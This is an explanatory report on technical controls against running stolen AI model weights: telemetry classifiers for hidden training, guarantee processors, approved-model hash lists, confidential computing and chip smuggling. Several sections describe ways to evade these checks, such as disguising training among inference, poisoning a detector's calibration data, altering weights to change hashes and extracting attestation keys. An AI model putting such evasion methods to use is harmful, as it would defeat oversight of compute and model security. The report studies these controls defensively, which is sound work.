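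Those counters are the cheapest basis for a meter but also the weakest. Nvidia built them for debugging, and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Ansari would use them for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate. For agreements between countries, Ansari would rely on a separate processor in a sealed enclosure. Petrie's off-switch could also serve as a meter, since each of its thousands of blocks holds an allowance that counts down, but the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface.

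An outsider can rely on a count only if the owner can't alter it before it reaches them. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari explain what this requires in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Protected firmware has to read the counters, so that the owner's software can't substitute other numbers. The chip then signs the readings with a fresh random number, as it does for attestation. The program that interprets the readings has to pass attestation too, because the owner could otherwise replace it with one that approves everything.

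A detailed log could expose trade secrets to whoever reads it, whether a cloud company, a regulator or a foreign inspector. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the owner could keep the log and hand it over only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box. Alternatively, regulators could receive it after a delay, when the secrets in it are out of date. In the most private version, the hardware checks the log itself and releases only a signed certificate that the total stayed under a limit.

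Adding up the totals that chips report can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends the result back with a note that 3,000 operations went into it. If A adds that figure to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 between them. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a separate tally for every chip whose work it has used, and send the whole list with its results. The receiving chip keeps the highest figure for each source, so it counts nothing twice. For a cluster of a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes.

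An owner could still cheat by stopping a training run halfway, saving the weights and loading them again as if they were ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor's explanation for data that enters from outside, or a long delay, such as three months, before the chips can use it. Small amounts of data could enter freely.

This rule was written for training, but it would also obstruct anyone who stole a model's weights. A 405-gigabyte file of weights is a large amount of unexplained data, so the thief would have to deceive an auditor or wait three months. No AI chip enforces such a rule today.

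### Why a training threshold misses inference

Suppose every AI chip had a perfect meter, and a thief was running a stolen model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token, which in some models are only part of the total). At two operations per active parameter, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations.

Give this thief 1,000 chips, each doing 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about a tenth of an H100's rated speed. Together they do 2 × 10¹⁷ operations and generate a million tokens every second. The time they need to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is:

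10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁷) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years

By then the model would have generated 500 trillion tokens. The chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 19 months.

Even these figures are generous to the rules, because the thresholds count only training.

A separate limit for inference that covered the thief's eight chips would also apply to almost everyone who owns an AI server, including honest businesses. A FLOP budget in a licence would also restrict honest businesses along with the thief.

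Baker and colleagues propose comparing the total with the owner's declared work, which is more useful, but only if someone can check the declarations. Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could do this by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. For example, an employee might declare that a group of chips is running the company's customer-service model but load a stolen model instead. If the chips had recorded hashes of their outputs, a second run with the declared weights would produce different hashes and expose the switch. Scher and Thiergart say a mutually trusted data centre would be difficult to achieve, but a company that only wanted to check its own staff could use its own data centre.

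### Telling training from inference

Without a trustworthy declaration, a verifier has to infer the job from measurements. Training and inference differ physically. Both begin with a forward pass, in which the chip runs data through the model. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Finally, an update changes the weights. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

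According to Ansari, earlier classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in settings where nobody was trying to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari tested detection when somebody is trying to hide it. They recorded nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine kinds of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. From about 117 GPU-hours of recordings, they built a classifier that separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training.

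They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. Some disguises varied how busy the chip was, while others used little memory or scattered a few training steps through a lot of inference. New disguises often worked at first, but the classifier caught every one after being retrained on examples.

In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. One trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second recordings, so that neither recording was mostly training. Such attacks initially escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other attacks of this type, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the ones it had not seen. When training was spread over several GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6%, because traffic between the chips is also a sign of training.

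These results assume that the readings are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* explores measuring how long computations and memory accesses take on the GPU, instead of relying on the chip's own counters. Another job competing for the same hardware changes those times.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured from outside the GPU, clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recording the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 other jobs, including an idle GPU. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The most recognisable sign was a brief dip in power draw during the update at the end of each training step, probably because the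 update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training. After learning from three of them, the classifier usually caught the fourth at least 99% of the time. The exception was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, so each update is very short. When they hid occasional LoRA updates among ordinary inference, the classifier caught 48% to 88% of them, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be expensive for a large training run.

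In November, Kimpson (2026) reversed the approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The detector learns only from examples of the declared work, in this case an idle chip and a chip running inference, and flags everything else. This makes evasion harder, because a disguise has to closely resemble the declared work rather than merely look unlike training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 GPU. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five disguises. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few for a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. At that rate, though, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would produce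 more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would need a way to sort them.

The detector's accuracy depends on the recordings it learns from, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chips. If the verifier forgets to record some kind of declared work, the detector constantly raises alarms on it, and the verifier soon notices. It is harder to notice when an operator secretly trains a model during the recording. When Kimpson added just 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarms on honest work that would have suggested a fault. Testing the detector on ordinary training didn't expose the problem either, because it still flagged that.

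The experiment used a small model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts a disguise to evade it. Even so, the three experiments are fairly strong evidence that a verifier with trustworthy measurements can detect most hidden training on a GPU.

### Recognising inference does not identify the model

None of this helps to find a stolen model, because running one is inference, which Kimpson's scheme permits. A more detailed classifier might narrow down which model a chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, another system from 2026, which identified types of inference job with 87% to 93% accuracy. But its measuring tool makes a job take roughly 13 to 54 times as long, so nobody could leave it on in a working data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that use physical signals, such as magnetic fields, to recover a neural network's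 architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers). An inspector might use the same signals to work out roughly what sort of model a chip is running.

This could expose a thief who declares a small model and runs a large one, but it wouldn't distinguish a stolen copy from a lawful one. Models with different weights can also share an architecture, so an openly published model and a stolen one with the same layers would probably produce very similar signals.

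Stored measurements might become useful later. Petrie and Aarne point out that a verifier could run an improved classifier over old logs and might catch an operator who had previously escaped notice. If a developer discovered that its model had been stolen and described the architecture, inspectors could search old recordings for chips that had run something similar. Any matches would give them places to investigate, but would not prove that those chips had run the stolen model.

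Proving which model a chip is running requires checking the weights. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing their code or data. Petrie and Aarne describe early work in this direction by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, the CPU and GPU use built-in keys to sign a record of the software on the machine and any data or code loaded later. An auditor with that record could compare the hash of the weights with that of a stolen file.

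However, the thief would have to agree to create the record. Petrie and Aarne note that this method does not stop an owner from using other software that keeps no record.

### A processor that watches the chip

The most ambitious approach puts the checks in hardware that the owner can't bypass. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, develops Dalrymple's idea for a security system called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The system has a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, a sealed enclosure around both, and rules that an authorized group can update.

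**The guarantee processor** sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It has access to all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, and to some of what happens inside it. It can encrypt outgoing data and sign "receipts" that record which data the chip processed and how. Other guarantee processors can combine these receipts into a broader claim, such as that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the details. Inference also produces receipts, which could show what model was running and whether its safeguards were on.

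Petrie and Aarne prefer to place the processor on the only path by which data can enter the AI chip. The network card is a promising location because data-centre operators can replace it without redesigning the chip. The processor could repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the answers, so it would not have to rely on the chip's own reports. Because it would repeat only a sample, it could be much less powerful than the chip it checks. Repeating the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

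The enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Its walls could contain a fine conducting mesh, so that cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties and sets off a response. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in voltage, and a battery would keep them working when the machine is unplugged.

After tampering, the system wipes the secrets it needs to sign receipts and decrypt data. If it enforces rules about future use, it must also ruin the chip before an attacker can disable those rules. Besides microscopic fuses, Petrie and Aarne suggest a surge of stored electricity or a reactive material that burns critical parts of the chip. Cooling is difficult because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must pass through the sealed wall.

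The rules are in the guarantee processor's firmware. Some owners might use the system only to prove claims about their work, while others would have chips that refuse forbidden jobs. Several approved parties must sign a change to the rules, as with Petrie's shared licences. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones, and an update could change who approves later updates.

This flexibility makes it possible to respond to new dangers, but it also lets a future majority add surveillance. Dalrymple originally proposed permanent limits on what later rules could require. The flexHEG designers concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this. Permanent limits would require a precise definition of something like a "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start because nobody could update it.

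Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach for the full design. They estimate that a chip maker would need one to four years to build the hardware into its leading chips, and that these would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. But chips too old for frontier training can still run a stolen model, so a thief could use chips without the processor for much longer.

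Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but this does much less than a processor that controls everything entering the chip.

### A rule that only approved models may run

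Among the rules that the flexHEG designers discuss is a list of workloads that chips would always run, even without a licence. An authority would sign a particular job as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. A stricter rule would make the chip refuse any model that isn't on the list. It could work like this:

1. A developer submits a model, and the authority signs a hash of its weights and of the program that runs it.
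2. When an owner loads a model, the guarantee processor computes the hash of the incoming files.
3. If the processor finds a valid signature for that hash, it lets the chip run the model. Otherwise it blocks the job.

Suppose the thief has taken a model that its developer has not yet released. The model isn't on the list, so the chips won't run it, even if they have valid licences and are in the location given in their export papers. This works even if nobody knows about the theft, whereas location checks, ordinary chip licences and meters can't block a stolen model in this way.

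The rule does much less to block copies of a model already in use. The developer's own servers need permission to run the model, so its hash is on the list, and an exact copy has the same hash. To block the copy, the authority would have to approve the model only for particular chips. The flexHEG designers call a version of this "controlled deployment", and it depends on encrypting the weights so that other chips can't read them.

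If a thief changes the last decimal place of one weight in a stolen model, the model will behave almost exactly as before but have a completely different hash. The altered model would get past a chip that blocks only banned hashes, but a chip that runs only models with approved hashes would still block it.

The same strictness would inconvenience honest users. A hospital that fine-tunes an approved model on its own records also ends up with a new hash, and would need a new approval each time. To reduce this burden, the guarantee processor might accept a modified model if its receipts show that it began as an approved one and received only a limited amount of further training. A thief who has only a file of weights would not have these receipts. Accepting any model that closely resembled an approved one would be riskier, since a slightly altered stolen copy would easily pass.

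An authority would also have to approve scientific software, much of which multiplies large tables of numbers supplied by the user. If one of those tables contains a stolen model's weights, an approved program could do much of the model's arithmetic. To prevent this, the authority would need to approve programs together with their data, or limit how much data could enter. Users might also split a model up, and the flexHEG designers acknowledge that a guarantee processor has no straightforward way to tell whether a neural network is a complete system or part of a larger one.

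The designers also suggest letting small groups of chips run anything, provided their outside connections are too slow for them to join a larger cluster. They argue that restricting small-scale computing is mostly futile because criminals will always find a few unrestricted chips. The exemption is sensible for rules about large training runs, but it might well cover an eight-chip server, which would leave inference on that server unrestricted. Without the exemption, every university laboratory with such a server would need approval for each model it ran.

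If each country could approve models for its own chips, a government that had stolen a model could approve it. The flexHEG designers warn that letting countries grant their own permissions could undermine international rules. If several governments had to approve each model, one of them could delay a rival's models for commercial or political reasons.

Permanent approvals are dangerous because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. Approvals that expire or can be withdrawn would avoid this, but they would give the approvers power over every business that depends on the model. Requiring the developer's signature as well would make most sense as a protection against theft, since a developer is unlikely to approve a stranger's chips. It would still be unclear what to do if the developer goes bankrupt or the thief also steals its signing key.

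Chandra and colleagues propose a more democratic answer, a pledging system for AI agents. To give weight to the number of people as well as their wealth, the system adds the square roots of the pledges on each side and squares the result. If five supporters pledge 4 units each, their side scores 100, while one opponent who pledges 36 units scores 36, so the supporters win despite pledging less in total. But the vote can only release computing power up to a safety limit certified by somebody else. The scheme also excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, so an authority would still have to decide about the most dangerous models.

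### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

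The table gives the ratings most relevant here. Ansari did not assess the mechanisms against stolen models, so the last column is inferred from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main reasons | Could it identify a stolen model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Currently deployable | Companies already collect them for billing, but each covers only its own customers | No |
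| Workload classification | Currently deployable if owners cooperate; near-term if they try to evade it | High accuracy on undisguised jobs; little testing against disguises | No |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Sites already meter power, but other large computing jobs look similar | No |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype | No |
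| Attestation of workloads through confidential computing | Requires R&D | Weak support for large clusters; known attacks on protected processors | Yes, if the owner takes part |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take several years | Yes, with a rule that checks the weights |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype; no agreed way to choose signatories or handle one that doesn't respond | No |

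The rating for workload classification already looks somewhat dated. In April, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so in June, and the two experiments with current probes followed in September and November. Those experiments strengthen the case for detecting hidden training but don't change the last column. Ansari rates on-chip metering low, even though the H100 already counts its operations, because the rating is for a meter that could enforce a limit against an owner who wants to cheat.

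Ansari also argues that governance hardware can work without being unbreakable. Breaking it only has to cost companies and criminals more than obeying the rules, and tampering by governments only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find. This standard suits a treaty covering thousands of chips better than it suits preventing theft, since a thief may need to break only eight chips.

Most of the 20 mechanisms are for training, and Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing inference. The most promising route Ansari mentions is to use guarantee processors to prove that certain work did not take place. An owner would produce receipts for everything the chips did over a month and show that the receipts account for all of the chips' capacity. The guarantee processor could also certify when a chip was idle or offline, so an owner couldn't explain missing receipts by claiming that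 the machine was off.

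## Encrypting weights so that only approved chips can run them

Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported confidential computing since the H100, so a developer can encrypt its weights for particular chips without a guarantee processor.

Location checks, licences and meters act on the chips that run a stolen model. The thief owns those chips, so the controls must already be built into them and must withstand an owner who wants to remove them. Encryption acts on the developer's chips. The developer wants it to work, can adopt it without a law or treaty, and has to equip only the servers that run its own models. A thief who copies an encrypted file can't decrypt it on any of their own chips.

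### OpenAI's proposal of 2024

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) calls for six new security measures for AI infrastructure, starting with trusted computing for AI accelerators. It notes that a developer can't keep weights offline like a cryptocurrency wallet, because customers and researchers need to use them.

OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine and receive the weights in encrypted form. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, which would let a developer encrypt a model so that only a particular group of GPUs could decrypt it.

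It described the technology as "nascent" and did not expect it to be flawless, since the CPU versions had already had vulnerabilities. Even with better engineering, a chip would still have to decrypt the weights to use them, which limits the protection. In principle, homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) concludes that it isn't yet mature enough for AI inference.

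### How the key reaches the chip

Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Their reference design works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The decryption key stays on a separate key server.
2. A machine with AI chips starts a protected area, whose memory even the machine's own operating system can't read. A small program inside it copies in the encrypted file.
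3. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains a hash of this program and a public key for the session.
4. The key server checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the session's public key and sends it back, so that only this protected area can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model.

With an Nvidia GPU, step 5 has another stage. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the CPU encrypts the weights again before sending them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them in a region of its memory that hardware firewalls close off from the operating system and the cloud company's staff.

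The key server can also keep a log of every key it releases. If an employee secretly started an extra copy of the model on the company's approved machines, the request for a key would appear in the log. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

### What companies have deployed

Companies have used confidential computing mostly to protect customers' data. In November 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few business customers. The service is meant to let OpenAI's models process a customer's prompts without OpenAI being able to read them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere makes a similar promise for its Model Vault product and plans to publish the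 software so that auditors can check it. Apple, Google and Meta also run systems of this kind, according to the online essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

These services use much of the same technology, which can hide a developer's weights from a cloud company as well as users' prompts from the developer. But a developer could offer such a service and still keep unencrypted copies of the weights elsewhere. No laboratory seems to have announced that its best model exists in unencrypted form only inside protected hardware.

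Outsiders also struggle to check the systems. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for an open alternative, points out that Google's version is closed-source and that Anthropic's paper described the approach but supplied nothing others could deploy.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard specifically for protecting model weights. It is for developers who have to put a model on a customer's machines, for example in a government's own cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes an OPAQUE executive as saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The developer lists the conditions the machines must meet, and a key server releases the decryption key only to machines that prove they meet them. The developer can also withdraw access later.

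OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on separate Intel and AMD servers. The public version is a developer preview whose 91 tests use made-up attestation evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic check. Passing them shows that the logic works, but not that a particular machine is secure.

Chip makers have been extending the protection to larger groups of chips, which matters because big models don't fit on one. Nvidia's B200 can encrypt the traffic between the eight GPUs in a server. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs (VentureBeat). Nvidia announced it in January 2026 and expected partners to start selling it in the second half of that year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

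### The cost in speed

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare the same chips with the protection on and off. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith tested a single H100. Without protection, it generated 17.7% more tokens per second on a small model and 21.1% more on a larger one. Measured against the unprotected speed, as in the table below, protection slowed generation by 15% and 17.5%. It also made users wait 22% and 28% longer for the first token. Wang and colleagues recommend planning for 15% to 25% extra capacity.

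Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they also report the high ones.

| Benchmark | Hardware | Job | Speed lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference, 7 billion weights | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference, 30 billion weights | 17.5% |
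| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Inference, 8 billion weights | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, improved software | Inference, 72 billion weights | Typically about 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, improved software | Inference, 229 billion weights | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

The models differ from row to row, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The large gap between standard and improved software does have a clear explanation, though. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down at all. The delay comes from communication, because encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU hands the GPU a task. One model in the B200 tests needed about 185 of these handovers for every step of generating tokens:

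185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

That agrees well with the measured time per step, which rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software that bundles the handovers, or lets the GPU keep working while results travel back, avoids most of the loss.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid and slows their shared operations by about 10%. This slows training more than inference because GPUs exchange more data during training.

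Loading the model also takes longer. In one measurement, data entered a protected GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, eight GPUs sharing a 405-gigabyte model would each take about 15 seconds to load their part instead of one second, a delay that hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks.

Lost speed therefore no longer looks like a strong reason to leave weights unprotected during inference. With a 3% slowdown, a developer with 100,000 chips loses the work of 3,000. But neither benchmark tested whether the protection withstands an attack.

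### Thefts that encryption stops

Encryption works best against the simplest thefts. If the intruder copies the 405-gigabyte file from the company's storage, or someone steals a disk from the data centre, they get what looks like random numbers. Even a hacker who controls the server's operating system, or a dishonest technician at the cloud company, should be unable to read the weights while the model is running.

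Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could store the encrypted file until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher, an attack called "harvest now, decrypt later". Changing the key after the theft doesn't help, because the stolen copy still opens with the old one. The key is also much easier to smuggle out than the weights, because it is typically only 32 bytes long.

### Thefts that it doesn't stop

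**Taking over the key server.** The most convenient key service is one run by the same cloud company that stores the weights. With this setup, someone who breaks into the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted file and add themselves to the list of who may decrypt it, without attacking any hardware.

The developer could instead run its own key server, which removes that risk but is hard to do securely. It could also put the key server inside a protected area, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights effectively requires this for its top two security levels, which are meant to withstand thieves from state-sponsored groups up to the most capable governments.

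**Changing the approved program.** Attestation establishes which program is running, but a malicious program can pass if the developer has approved it. An insider could add a few lines that copy the decrypted weights to another server. If nobody notices before the developer approves the new version, its hash goes on the approved list and the key server releases the key as usual. An outsider who hacked the computers that build the program could make the same change without touching the source code.

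The best defence is to let several parties read the source code, build the program separately and check that they all get the same result. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could run a version with a known flaw, let it fetch the key and then exploit the flaw.

**Exploiting a mistake.** *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes breaches in November 2026 at two companies that sell private inference. At NEAR AI, the model-serving software inside the protected area had a flaw, and the company had never set a password for the software's administrative functions. An attacker reached those functions through a second flaw and ran malicious code. Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August but not the other steps in the attack. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that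 bypassed the protection.

Both companies use the technology to keep customers' prompts private, but the same risk applies to weights. An attacker who can run code inside the protected area of a closed model may be able to read its weights, however good the hardware is.

Someone could get around the encryption by finding a readable copy of the weights. A developer that trains a model outside protected hardware has readable weights before it encrypts anything. It can destroy those copies afterwards, but it has to find all of them, including backups. It could instead train the model inside protected hardware from the start. Asad and Grunseid's overhead figure of 10–13% may be a poor guide for a frontier model, because they used one server and did not measure traffic between servers.

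In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1 argues that security is only as good as the least secure chip and data centre in use. A developer that protects its H100s but also serves the model from A100s has to keep unencrypted weights on the A100s, so a thief would target those instead.

### Physical attacks on the protected hardware

In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, named after the trusted execution environment (TEE), the technical term for the protected area. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025), and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). Two similar attacks from the previous month, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type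 of memory.

The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors on fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the CPU's protections, so breaking those was enough to undermine the GPU's attestation. An attacker could run an AI model with no protection while the attestation reports looked normal.

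For encrypted weights, this breaks step 4. A key server can't distinguish a valid signature from a protected machine from one made by someone who has extracted that machine's key. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE's standard has the same limit. Guarding the developer's data centre may not be enough, because attestation doesn't show who owns a machine, and the attacker could have extracted the key from a server bought for the purpose. The key server could refuse such requests by also checking them against a list of the developer's own machines, so the attacker would have to get to one of those machines.

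The chip makers do not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because the technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel (2025) likewise said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

That position is defensible for a product that mainly protects cloud customers from other software and remote intruders. It is less suitable for protecting weights, because RAND calls for hardware that also resists physical attacks for models that need its top two security levels. By the makers' own account, these processors don't meet that requirement, so the site's physical security has to provide the missing protection. OpenAI's 2024 proposal includes round-the-clock monitoring, rules that nobody works alone, and remote switches that wipe data if someone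 breaks in. A developer can insist on these measures in its own data centre, but has much less control when the model runs on a customer's premises, which is the situation OPAQUE designed its standard for.

Other attacks need no special equipment. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's protections that used only software, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered a model's weights from patterns in encrypted data. Chipmakers can often fix flaws in software or firmware, but a fix doesn't recover weights that have already been stolen.

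### Why one usable copy is enough

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights once they have been decrypted. The owner of a stolen password can change it, and a chip maker can revoke the certificate of a chip whose private key has been extracted, but decrypted weights will run on an ordinary GPU that never contacts a key server. The thief can also copy the file to other machines or sell it.

The developer can change its keys, withdraw its approvals and re-encrypt its remaining copies, but these steps affect only machines that still need a key. Retiring the model and training a better one would not make the stolen version any less capable.

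A thief has to succeed only once, so the developer has to protect every readable copy for as long as the model matters. Suppose a model runs on 1,000 servers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% in the first year and 26% over three years. The real probabilities are unknown, but even a small risk per server can be too high for a large deployment.

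Once the weights have leaked, only a control on the thief's chips, such as a guarantee processor that rejects unapproved models, could still stop the model from running. If those chips are H100s, their confidential-computing features won't help, because the thief can leave them off.

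## Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers supply a large market where an intruder could buy eight second-hand H100s to run a stolen model, but renting is usually easier.

### How many chips smugglers move

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. People usually quote its median estimate of 140,000.

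CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in other countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, order large batches directly from server builders and pass on part of each order. CNAS ran the simulation many times with different guesses for inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of orders, drawing on press reports where it could. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

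A newer estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) approaches the number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, discounts claims that may be false, and scales up the total for smuggling that nobody detected. At the Chinese end, it multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. (A faster chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent.)

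| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, chips | 2024 | About 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, chips | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two estimates for 2024 agree fairly well, but Epoch AI based its second method on CNAS's model, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The first method depends mostly on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI puts this share at about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but thinks anything from 10% to 80% is plausible. Two cases also account for about 90% of the computing power in its list of diverted chips, and no court has ruled on either.

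Trade records provide some independent support. A separate analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Customs offices often count differently, but this gap is large. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

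For someone with a stolen model, the total matters less than whether eight chips are easy to buy. They seem to be easy to buy in China, where selling restricted chips is not illegal, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, reporters found dozens of sellers there, many of whom handled dozens of chips a month. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, enough to fill seven eight-chip servers like the intruder's.

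### The $2.5 billion case and Megaspeed

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that, at the defendants' direction, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

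The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors give a value for the diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China.

The defendants allegedly used thousands of the replica servers described earlier to pass inspections. Before a Commerce Department visit, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Some of these replicas had already stood in for real servers at the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

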